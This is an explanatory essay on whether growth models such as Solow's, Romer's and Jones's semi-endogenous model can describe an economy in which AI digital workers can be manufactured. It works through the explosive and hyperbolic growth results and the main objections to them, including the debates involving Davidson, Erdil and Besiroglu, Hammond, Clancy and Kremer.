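# Can growth theory describe an economy of digital workers?

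## What growth models assume about workers and ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and what determines how fast. Its models use a few equations to describe how workers and machines produce goods, how machines accumulate and, in most versions since 1990, how research improves technology. Economists built them to explain countries like the United States, where income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). Some economists and AI researchers now apply the same equations to an economy staffed largely by digital workers. A digital worker is an AI system that runs on computer hardware, does a job a person could do, and can be copied for no more than the cost of running the copy.

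Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that American research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, while productivity has grown by one or two percent. Trammell and Korinek calculate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If the research workforce kept doubling at that pace, the equation that fits the American record implies that technology would improve by some 30 percent a year. Some economists consider this kind of result a serious implication of the theory. Critics call it mechanical extrapolation, because the equation came from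 data on people, who take decades to raise and train.

### Output, capital and technology

Most of the models start from a production function, an equation that gives total output for any combination of inputs. A common form is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, about one third in rich countries, measures how strongly output responds to capital: 1 percent more capital gives α percent more output. Economists usually estimate A as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not account for.

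Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, since a firm can build a second factory beside the first and staff it the same way. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent when α is one third, because each extra machine adds less than the one before (diminishing returns to capital).

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, Solow (1956) models an economy in which people save and invest a fixed share of output, and the labour force grows at a constant rate n set outside the model. If machines are scarce at the start, investment makes capital grow faster than labour. Output per machine then falls, so the same saving rate raises capital by a smaller percentage, and capital growth slows until it reaches n. Output then also grows at n, and output per worker stays constant. A country that saves more reaches higher output per worker, which then also stops growing.

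Only growth in technology, A, keeps output per worker rising. On a balanced growth path, output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. Because investment is a fixed share of output, capital and output must grow at the same rate. Output growth equals g_A (the growth rate of technology) plus α times capital growth plus (1−α) times labour growth. Setting capital growth equal to output growth and rearranging shows that output per worker grows at g_A/(1−α). Aghion, Jones and Jones use the same formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output per worker by 1.5 percent, because the richer economy also buys more machines. Solow took g_A as given rather than explaining it.

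### Why ideas are different from machines

Explaining g_A means explaining how an economy produces technology, which is an unusual product. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) bases its explanation on the distinction between rival and nonrival goods. A truck is rival because two firms cannot use it at the same time, but its design is nonrival because any number of firms can use it at once.

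Romer gives the example of a firm that uses 10,000 hours of engineering to design a disk drive, then makes 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double production, the firm needs another factory and another 100 workers, but not another design. If it had also doubled the engineering hours and designed a better drive, the two factories would have made 6 trillion megabytes a year. Economists call this increasing returns, because twice the inputs produce three times the output.

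Increasing returns get around Solow's limit. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, compares a new computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could do the same for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per person, and more researchers can enlarge that stock. Endogenous growth theory consists of models in which technological progress results from resources spent inside the economy, chiefly on research.

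### How fast technology grows

At the centre of these models is an idea production function, which turns research effort and existing technology into new technology:

dA/dt = c R^λ A^φ

Here dA/dt is the improvement in technology per unit of time, R is research effort (in the simplest case, the number of researchers) and c is a constant. The parallelisation exponent λ measures how much research output rises with the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much, but if it is below 1, they discover less than that because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect present research. If φ is positive, they help. If it is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries, so each further unit of technology takes more effort than the last.

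Romer set both exponents to 1. Dividing his equation by A gives g_A = cR, so a fixed number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever, and permanently doubling that number doubles the growth rate. He acknowledged how much depends on φ being exactly 1, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out, and saw no sign in recent history that they were.

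*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) draws on the growth records of the industrial countries to change the equation so that φ lies below 1. In this semi-endogenous version, research still drives growth, but ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers.

How fast they must multiply follows in a few steps. Divide the idea production function by A:

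g_A = c R^λ / A^(1−φ)

On a balanced growth path the left side is constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_R. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = [λ/(1−φ)] g_R = r g_R

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. If r is 0.32 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 percent a year (0.32 × 4). Estimates of r for the whole US economy, which compare growth in research effort with growth in productivity, are typically around 0.32. The 2017 figures from Bloom and colleagues imply about 0.29 if λ is 1, and Trammell and Korinek use one third.

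Multiplying 1.28 by the 1.5 from the production function gives 1.9 percent growth in output per worker, very near the American record. The fit is a little too close, given how Jones divided up the 2 percent in his 2021 paper. He attributed 0.5 points to longer schooling and 0.2 to a rising share of people in work, which left 1.3 for TFP. (His 1.3 includes the extra machines that result from better technology, so it is not the same quantity as the 1.28 above.) Of that 1.3, he attributed 0.3 to a better allocation of resources, mainly because discrimination kept fewer women and Black Americans out of jobs that suited them, and the remaining 1.0 to ideas. About two thirds of the contribution from ideas reflected a growing share of the workforce doing research, and only a third reflected population growth.

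Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and his split of the last percentage point depends on a value for r that he imposed. Still, neither years of schooling nor the share of workers in research can rise forever. Once they level off, research effort grows only as fast as the population, and with 1 percent population growth Jones's numbers give long-run growth of about 0.3 percent a year. For an economy of human workers, the semi-endogenous model therefore points to a slowdown from 2 percent and implies that growth over the past century was above its balanced-path rate.

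### The facts the models had to fit

Growth models first had to match steady growth at the frontier, meaning in the richest and most technologically advanced economies. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts growth in US income per person at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. The split of income between workers and owners of capital has also been fairly stable, with workers getting around two thirds. Economists call these two regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in the 1950s. The production function above implies a stable split because capital earns the share α of income in competitive markets.

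Economists tend to revise growth models that don't fit the Kaldor facts. In a well-known model of automation by Joseph Zeira, α rises as machines take over more tasks, so the growth rate and capital's share of income should both have risen since the Industrial Revolution. Neither did for most of the twentieth century, so Aghion and colleagues revise the model.

Romer's version and the semi-endogenous one differ in what they predict when research effort rises. Bloom and colleagues measure effort as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of college-educated men. It rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while TFP growth held steady or declined. If φ were 1, growth should have risen sharply, whereas a φ well below 1 is compatible with what happened.

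### Notation, and two kinds of fast growth

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y, K, L | Output, capital, number of workers |
| A | Level of technology |
| α | Percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital |
| R | Research effort |
| λ | Parallelisation exponent |
| φ | Effect of existing technology on new research |
| r | Returns to research, λ/(1−φ) |
| g_A, g_R | Growth rates of technology and of research effort |
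| n | Growth rate of the human labour force |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily one task's output can replace another's |

Some papers, including those by Bloom and colleagues and by Trammell and Korinek, use β for 1−φ, so r becomes λ/β. A β of 3 is the same as a φ of −2.

Explosive growth and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses "explosive" to mean that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year. Growth is hyperbolic if the growth rate keeps rising so fast that output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. An economy that grew by 40 percent every year would be explosive but not hyperbolic, because ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year today, with a growth rate proportional to its size, would reach infinity in 100 years, but its growth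 rate would not pass 30 percent until about year 97. No real economy can reach infinity, so if a model predicts hyperbolic growth, at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before that date.

### What the models take for granted about workers

Solow opened his 1956 paper by writing that every theory depends on assumptions that are not quite true. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend sensitively on it, and warned against crucial assumptions that are unrealistic. The models above make several assumptions about labour that economists rarely had reason to worry about, because they are close to true for human beings.

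In growth models, demography sets the number of workers. Solow's labour force grows at a fixed rate n whatever happens in the economy, and Romer held population constant. The published projections of world output to 2100 that Davidson examined all take labour from outside the model too, often from United Nations population forecasts. Jones defends the practice by arguing that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, so steady exponential growth is natural for population in a way that it is not for schooling.

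Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add, which is tied to one person. Someone who can add cannot be in two places at once, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill disappears when its owner dies. But he lists software among the nonrival goods. A digital worker has both a nonrival and a rival part. The trained AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to duplicate, while the chip that runs each copy is an ordinary rival machine.

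The models also assume that people work at similar speeds. Romer measures labour by the number of people and skill by years of training. In his equations, an engineer in 1990 has the same skill as an equally trained engineer in 1890, and discovers more only because the stock of existing ideas, A, is larger. The equations have no variable for how quickly a person thinks. This omission matters little when the fastest researcher in a field is perhaps a few times quicker than the average.

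Finally, the models assume that an economy can invest output to accumulate capital but cannot turn output into workers. Solow mentioned this only in a footnote, to explain why a theorem he had proved with Paul Samuelson did not apply: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." The assumption was reasonable for the period his model describes. Davidson argues that it would have been wrong for most of history, when higher output supported a larger population and a larger population had more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Digital workers would restore it, because a firm could spend its revenue on chips and run another worker on each one.

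## What the models predict when workers can be manufactured

Digital workers would make labour an accumulable input, which an economy can increase by investing part of its output. The economy's growth rate then depends on the cost of a digital worker and on how technology changes.

### Buying workers while technology stands still

Suppose that digital workers can do every job and that technology never changes. The economy can now buy all of its inputs, and if it doubles them, it doubles output. Since investors pay for machines and digital workers alike, both count as capital, K, and the production function becomes

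Y = A K

Economists call this the AK model. A is now the yearly output from a dollar's worth of capital. Each year the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by sAK − δK, and dividing by K gives a growth rate of

sA − δ

With s at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, an A of 0.5 gives growth of 5 percent a year, and an A of 2 gives 50 percent. In both cases the growth rate is constant. Digital workers end the diminishing returns that stopped growth in Solow's model, but they don't by themselves make growth accelerate.

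A depends heavily on the price of a digital worker. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) fit a production function to the US economy of 2019 and then let investors buy workers at a fixed price. They find that A is 0.5 if a digital worker costs about $73,000 and 2 if one costs about $10,000. They estimate the price at $15,000, assuming that AI software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. This makes A about 1.5, so an economy that invests 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year, before depreciation.

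Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 to set up one digital worker looks too low. Their example chip costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, and does the work of about 1.6 brains, so each worker costs about $38,000 to set up. Their figure is closer to the cost of a year's work. At $38,000, A falls to about 0.8. If 30 percent of the capital wears out each year, which is reasonable for chips that last three years, even an economy that invests 40 percent of its output grows by only about 2 percent a year. But they also cite evidence that the price of computation halves roughly every two and a half years, and after two halvings the same calculation gives growth of more than 50 percent. They leave out the cost of robot bodies and accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at the prices of the time if the brain performs 10^16 operations per second. The model clearly relates growth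 to price, but nobody knows the price well enough to predict a growth rate from it.

Firms will buy digital workers only when they cost less than people. Trammell and Korinek point out that this could happen without machines getting cheaper. If someone can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machine eventually becomes cheaper than people.

Technology has also improved over time. If it improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model, as Solow assumed, A rises and so does the growth rate. If A grows by 1.3 percent a year, the economy that starts at 5 percent growth passes 30 percent after about 75 years. Its growth rate keeps rising after that, although output remains finite at every date. People who expect to be far richer might save less, which would lower s. Trammell and Korinek show that saving could not fall fast enough to stop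 the acceleration unless people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

### Letting output pay for research

Digital workers could also do research. Higher output can then fund more researchers, who improve technology and raise output again. But ideas also get harder to find, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

In the production function Y = A K^d, d is the percentage by which output rises when all the accumulable inputs rise by 1 percent. In the AK model, d is 1. If output rises by 1 percent and stays there, the budgets for research and investment also rise by 1 percent. The extra research eventually raises technology, and therefore output, by r percent, where r is the returns to research. The extra machines and digital workers raise output by another d percent. In total, a lasting 1 percent rise in output pays for inputs that raise output by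 r + d percent.

If r + d is more than 1, each rise in output funds a larger one and growth accelerates. Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs. If r + d is less than 1, each rise is smaller than the one before, and growth fades unless something outside this feedback loop, such as a growing population, sustains it.

In an economy of human workers, only technology and machines accumulate. With d at one third and r at 0.32, the sum is about 0.65, so growth cannot sustain itself. If digital workers replace people everywhere, d rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Both cases use the same estimate of r, so the result does not depend on research becoming easier, but it assumes that an estimate from human researchers also holds for machines.

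Erdil and Besiroglu express the condition as a threshold for d. If r is 0.32, growth becomes hyperbolic when d exceeds 0.68. Their algebra is correct, and Trammell and Korinek arrive at an equivalent inequality. But the threshold depends on how technology enters the production function. In the equation above, A multiplies everything else, so better technology raises output even if the other inputs don't change. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out a worst case in which output needs technology and the other inputs in fixed proportions. Hyperbolic growth then requires r to exceed 0.5 even if d is 1, so an r of 0.32 is too low. The original threshold also rises by as much as r falls, so if the true value of r is 0.2, d must exceed 0.8.

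### How far away infinity is

An economy above the threshold reaches infinite output at a finite date in the model, but the date may be very distant. Let x be the size of the economy relative to its size today, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = g x^Φ

The growth rate is g x^(Φ−1), which starts at g and rises with x if Φ is more than 1. Dividing both sides by x^Φ and integrating from x = 1 gives

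(1 − x^(1−Φ)) / (Φ−1) = g t

As x goes to infinity, x^(1−Φ) shrinks to zero. The blow-up date is therefore

t = 1 / ((Φ−1) g)

With Φ at 1.5 and initial growth of 5 percent a year, output in the model becomes infinite after 40 years. Growth passes 30 percent in year 33, when the economy is 36 times its original size.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the exponent Φ simplifies to 2 − 1/(r + d) when λ is 1. If r + d is 1.32, Φ is about 1.24, and an economy that starts at 5 percent growth takes 82 years to reach infinite output. If d is only 0.7, which puts r + d just above the threshold of 1, it takes about 1,000 years. An economy that starts at 20 percent takes a quarter of the time in either case. These figures assume that capital and technology already grow in their long-run proportions, which they would not do in the first years after digital workers arrived. Still, they show that hyperbolic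 growth need not become explosive soon. Growth accelerates whenever r + d exceeds 1, but how soon it becomes explosive also depends on how far r + d exceeds 1 and on the initial growth rate, which in turn depends on the price of a digital worker.

### Which results hold across models

Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century, as the semi-endogenous models imply. Those models predict explosive growth once capital can replace workers, and similar models in which population responds to output fit the acceleration in growth before 1900 reasonably well. He thinks AI that can replace human workers has more than a one in three chance of leading to explosive growth, and more than a 30 percent chance of arriving in time for that to happen by 2100. Multiplying these lower bounds, he concludes that explosive growth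 by 2100 is more than 10 percent likely. Elsewhere in the same work, he gives his actual estimate as about 30 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They conclude that if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning a probability between 33 and 66 percent. They warn against high confidence because the prediction applies the models to conditions in which nobody has observed them working.

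Trammell and Korinek translate the main models into a common notation and compare what happens when machines take over different kinds of work. They give no probabilities. The table shows their central results for an economy without fixed natural resources.

| Work that machines take over | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology constant | Constant, at sA − δ |
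| Production | Technology improves at a steady rate | Rises without limit, but output stays finite |
| Research only | r is one third, population grows at rate n | Technology growth rises from n/3 to n/2 |
| Research only | r is above 1 | Hyperbolic |
| Production and research | Semi-endogenous model | Hyperbolic |
| Production and research | Research has a maximum speed | Rises without limit, but output stays finite |

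Automating production speeds up growth in every version, provided that machines are cheap enough. Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. People still limit production in that case, so the research budget can grow only as fast as technology and population together. Technology growth is then r times (g_A + n), and solving for g_A gives rn/(1−r). With population growth of 1 percent, technology growth rises from a third of a percent to half a percent a year. A period of much faster growth would come first, as computing capacity moved into research, and it might last long enough for the digital researchers to work out how to automate everything else. (Estimates of r for computer hardware and AI software taken separately are above 1, which is one reason to doubt that a single r can describe the whole economy.)

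Some endogenous models contain forces that limit research however many researchers there are. Experiments may have to run in sequence, or innovators may stop investing because the next invention would end their profits too soon. Such forces can prevent an explosion driven by research, but steady technological progress is enough to make growth accelerate once machines do the producing, as the last row of the table shows.

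The agreement among these three works is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Erdil and Besiroglu build on the other two, and all three take their main estimate of r from Bloom and colleagues. The three works show that the conclusion holds under many changes to the equations. But it can fail if machines can't replace people in every task, since even a few essential tasks left to people could hold back the rest of the economy.

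In nearly every model with automated production, the share of income going to human labour falls towards zero as machines multiply. The models differ on wages, which are a shrinking share of a fast-growing total and so could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages don't change once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, existing workers gain on average. But wages can also fall, because when robots are very productive, investment in the equipment that makes people productive may stop.

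### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond rejects the whole approach in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), calling explosive growth in these models "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". A knife-edge result appears only if a parameter takes one exact value. In the AK model with constant technology, growth continues forever at a steady rate only if d is exactly 1. If d is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity.

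Hammond is right about that model in the very long run, but capital may expand enormously before growth stops. In the economy with s at 0.3, δ at 0.1 and A at 0.5, capital grows about 3,300-fold before growth stops if d is lowered from 1 to 0.95, but only 3.4-fold if d is two thirds. A value of d slightly below 1 therefore makes little difference for a long time, and anyone who cites diminishing returns against explosive growth has to argue that returns diminish strongly.

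The objection does not apply to models in which output funds research. These models produce accelerating growth for any d above 0.68, and nothing special happens at d = 1. Their knife edge is at r + d = 1, where growth is steady. Davidson uses the same kind of argument against theories of constant exponential growth, citing a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of endogenous models needs a knife-edge condition to produce such growth. Davidson includes semi-endogenous models in this criticism because they produce steady growth only if the population grows at a constant rate.

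An economist who reviewed Davidson's report disagreed about the semi-endogenous models. He replied that they were developed to avoid the exact parameter value that Romer's model needed, and that they relate productivity growth to the number of researchers whether or not that number grows exponentially. If population growth slows, productivity growth slows too, and the models still apply. This seems correct, and it also answers Hammond, because the models that Erdil and Besiroglu extend to digital workers are of this type. The reviewer thought explosive growth in output had almost no chance, but his reasons concerned what people would choose to buy and how much they would choose to work.

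Hammond's doubts about the parameter values are more serious. His Foundation for American Innovation essay cites the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, but that finding is already the reason r is as low as 0.32. Hammond also expects r to fall towards zero as AI workers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If that happened while d stayed at 1, the economy would return to the AK model, and growth would stop accelerating, though it could still be very fast. If d were also well below 1, growth would fade. Hammond doesn't estimate how fast r might fall.

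He also questions whether increasing returns in one part of an economy add up to increasing returns overall. A pizzeria can invest its revenue in better ways of making pizza, but when people get tired of pizza and switch to hamburgers, those ideas may be of little use. In growth models based on this point, a larger economy spreads its research over more products, so extra researchers need not raise the growth rate. This challenges the research loop directly and doesn't rely on any exact value. Davidson finds one such model, by Pietro Peretto, hard to believe. In it, new firms keep appearing and dilute research just enough to keep growth steady. One reason for his doubt is that the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many markets have become more concentrated.

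### Land and other fixed factors

So far, d has been 1 because the economy could produce more of every physical input. But it cannot produce more of the Earth's surface. Such an input, called a fixed factor, lowers d by its share of income if that share stays constant. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent, which leaves d at about 0.95.

If technology improves at a constant rate g_A set outside the model, land keeps growth from accelerating forever. In the long run, output grows at g_A divided by land's share. If g_A is 1.3 percent and land's share is 5 percent, that is 26 percent a year, still more than ten times today's rate. But with the saving and depreciation rates used above, an economy that starts at 6 percent growth takes more than a century to reach 20 percent.

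If output also funds research, including land changes the growth result much less. The condition r + d > 1 now means that r must exceed land's share of income, and r is 0.32 while land's share is only 0.05. Growth is still hyperbolic, and an economy that starts out growing at 5 percent a year blows up after 94 years instead of 82. The effect on wages is worse. More machines compete for the same land, so wages fall if robots are perfect substitutes for people and technology mainly improves the robots.

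Land's share may not stay at 5 percent. If natural resources are essential and other inputs cannot easily replace them, their share rises as everything else becomes abundant. If the estimate of r above is right, growth would stop accelerating once the share passed about 32 percent. Output could then grow only as fast as people and machines found ways to get more out of the same resources. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before this point, because the share is so low today and is not clearly rising.

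Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate the chance that some fixed factor would block explosive growth. They count one new bottleneck, the end of the link between output and population, during a roughly thirtyfold rise in the growth rate over history. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance of another before the growth rate rises another tenfold. One event is very little evidence, and after looking at the physical limits they settle on a range of 10 to 33 percent. By their figures, sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and cities cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They infer that output could grow about a hundredfold with no improvement in efficiency. An economy growing 30 percent a year would grow that much in less than 18 years.

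## Whether extrapolating a growth model is mechanical

The models that predict explosive growth use equations that economists wrote for human workers, and some economists do not trust the equations so far from the economies they describe. In 2023 Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*, debated the point at length. Matt Clancy is an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu is one of the two researchers behind *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Clancy's case runs roughly as follows:

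1. Growth models leave out most of what happens in an economy. Economists try to choose simplifications that make little difference in the economies they study.
2. An economy of digital workers would be unlike any of those economies.
3. Data from the old economies cannot show which simplifications would start to matter in the new one.
4. So the models' numerical predictions about digital workers deserve little trust.

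Clancy argues that the further economists take a model from the setting they designed it for, the more they should worry that one of its simplifications "might no longer be innocuous", though he does not say which one.

Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, for at least ten years. That means about 20 percent a year, which is lower than Davidson's threshold of 30 percent, but ten years of it would still bring as much growth as 90 years at 2 percent. Assuming AI can do most or all of the work that people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. They disagree much less about whether growth will speed up. Clancy thinks the models point to "faster economic growth, all else equal", and he expects faster growth himself. He also applies his scepticism to AI, arguing that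 if reasoning reveals little about situations with few data, machines that reason very well may change the world less than many people expect.

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond makes a related criticism of calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces chosen facts. He calls it "often little more than an exercise in curve fitting". As evidence, he points out that economists still disagree about why some countries are richer than others. He quotes the economist David Deming, who concluded from two studies that education and skills explain between 0 and 100 percent of the differences, depending on assumptions about the production function. That range is embarrassing, but it concerns income gaps between countries at one time, and economists could know more about why the richest economies grow.

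### Extending a trend or changing a cause

It is fair to call a forecast mechanical when it extends a trend, such as the forecast that American income per person will keep growing by 2 percent a year until 2100. That forecast requires no explanation of growth, and it is the same whether or not anyone builds a digital worker.

A causal model predicts something different when a cause changes. In the semi-endogenous model with r at 0.32, if research effort grows by 30 percent a year instead of 4 percent, technology eventually grows by 9.6 percent a year instead of 1.3 percent. Nobody has seen technology improve that fast, but the prediction follows from a claim about what researchers do, which economists can check against periods when the number of researchers changed.

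The calculation still assumes that r stays at 0.32 while research effort grows more than seven times as fast. So the critics' worry remains, but as a more specific question about which of the model's other numbers would change when labour does.

The economist who reviewed Davidson's report illustrated the difference between theory and trend with his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. Biologists who understand how hormones control growth can predict an adult's weight far better than anyone who extends the curve, even though the biology also depends on many thresholds being just right. He was warning against extrapolating the acceleration of the past 10,000 years without a theory. He did not object to changing a cause, and he thought the best argument for explosive growth was that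 AI researchers could multiply faster than human ones.

His example supports relying on theory rather than trends, but biologists trust their account of how children grow because they have watched a great many children grow up. Economists have never observed an economy fill with digital workers, so they have less reason to trust growth theory's account of how one would grow.

Expecting growth of 2 percent to continue is also an extrapolation, so the example gives that forecast no special support. The semi-endogenous model implies that growth will slow, because some of the causes of past growth cannot last. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75 percent. The share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than 25 percent in 1940 to more than 80 percent by 1993, which leaves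 little room for further increases.

Expert opinion doesn't clearly add much information beyond the past trend. Davidson describes a survey in which experts expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100. Each of them saw a 90 percent chance that the average would stay below 5 percent. But the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and told them nothing about the longer record or about anything that might speed up growth.

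Hammond's own forecast also relies on a fitted curve. He cites Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In 130 years of American data, Philippon finds one break, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. Hammond expects AI to raise the yearly amount in the same way, so that growth speeds up for a while and then slows. He may be right, but his forecast assumes that AI will affect growth as electricity did, which is what is in dispute.

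### Whether anything similar has happened before

Besiroglu's first reply to Clancy was that growth has accelerated before. Farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial societies grew much faster than farming ones. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson concludes from these figures only that it would be strange to rule out another rise, since growth has risen a great deal in the past and nobody fully understands why. He calls this argument the ignorance story.

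Besiroglu also pointed to catch-up growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, which have all had years of growth above 10 percent. These countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so we can learn little from them about how fast new ideas can arrive. But they do show that a society can build factories and reorganise its work at that speed, which is relevant because digital workers would need buildings, power stations and equipment.

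Clancy accepted both points as reasons to give explosive growth some chance. But he answered that economists don't usually attribute any of these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed the material world, yet they barely show up on a chart of American growth.

Besiroglu's third reply was meant to explain that chart. Those technologies did not replace workers in general, so the number of people who could have ideas still depended on births. Human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, which limited growth in output, and digital workers would remove that limit.

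The explanation is incomplete. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Besiroglu can explain this only if increases in schooling and in the share of people doing research offset the slowdown in population growth, by about the right amount, for a very long time.

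Clancy offered another explanation, taken from Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose inventing new technology involves many tasks, all necessary. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, which frees 1 percent of the researchers to work on the rest. But ideas are getting harder to find, so each task needs 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent. On this account, people have been automating research for a century without accelerating growth. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

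Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely need faster or complete automation. He expects such automation because earlier machines took over small pieces of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, while a sufficiently general AI system could take over many tasks at once. He and Clancy were by then both reasoning from growth models, and they disagreed mainly about how fast automation would proceed. Clancy listed reasons for delay, including robots, regulation, missing data and slow experiments. He fairly called several of Besiroglu's answers speculative, but his own estimate of the delays was equally a matter of judgement.

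### A prediction that failed

Later data contradicted at least one clear prediction of growth theory. Because Romer set φ to 1, his equation makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Since the early 1950s, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development has grown more than fivefold. If technology had been growing by 2 percent a year at the start of that period, Romer's equation implies that it would have been growing by more than 10 percent a year by the end.

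Jones (1995) showed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the prediction conflicts with the record of the industrial countries, so his own version sets φ below 1.

This episode gives Clancy and Hammond good reason for caution. A leading model was wrong by a factor of five after one input rose fivefold, and digital workers might raise the same input a thousandfold. But Jones found the faulty assumption in ordinary statistics and replaced it, which counts against the claim that old data cannot reveal a bad simplification.

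He could do so because the number of researchers had changed a lot. Past data cannot test an assumption about something that has never varied, such as how fast a researcher thinks. But population size has varied enormously, and before about 1880 labour was an accumulable input, as it would be again with digital workers.

### Population and ideas since the ice age

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used this older economy to test whether more people produce more ideas. In his simplest model, land is fixed. Better technology lets more people live on it, and the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. Each person also has the same chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can eventually use the invention, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Together these assumptions imply that the population's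 growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years. The human population was an estimated 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 3 billion in 1960. It grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600, and by 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer got nearly the same figure from the data after 200 BC alone, so the result does not depend on the oldest and least reliable estimates. If technology had advanced at a steady rate regardless of population, he should have found no relationship between the size of the population and its growth rate.

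Kremer also tried an early version of Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find. Growth still accelerates, though a little less sharply. If φ is 0 and land receives 10 percent of income, for example, population growth is proportional to the 0.9 power of population. The semi-endogenous equation therefore gives steady growth when population grows at a fixed rate, and accelerating growth when higher output supports more people. History contains both kinds of economy, and the equation roughly describes both, which is the strongest evidence that replacing human labour with an accumulable input is more than an algebraic trick.

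A second test used geography. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Kremer assumed that these five regions began with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, so the larger ones should have had more inventors and advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect on technology, the five regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 120.

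Five regions is a very small sample, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's model ranks the regions better than it predicts their population densities. It matches the density of the Old World in 1500 only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in his own regressions. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36.

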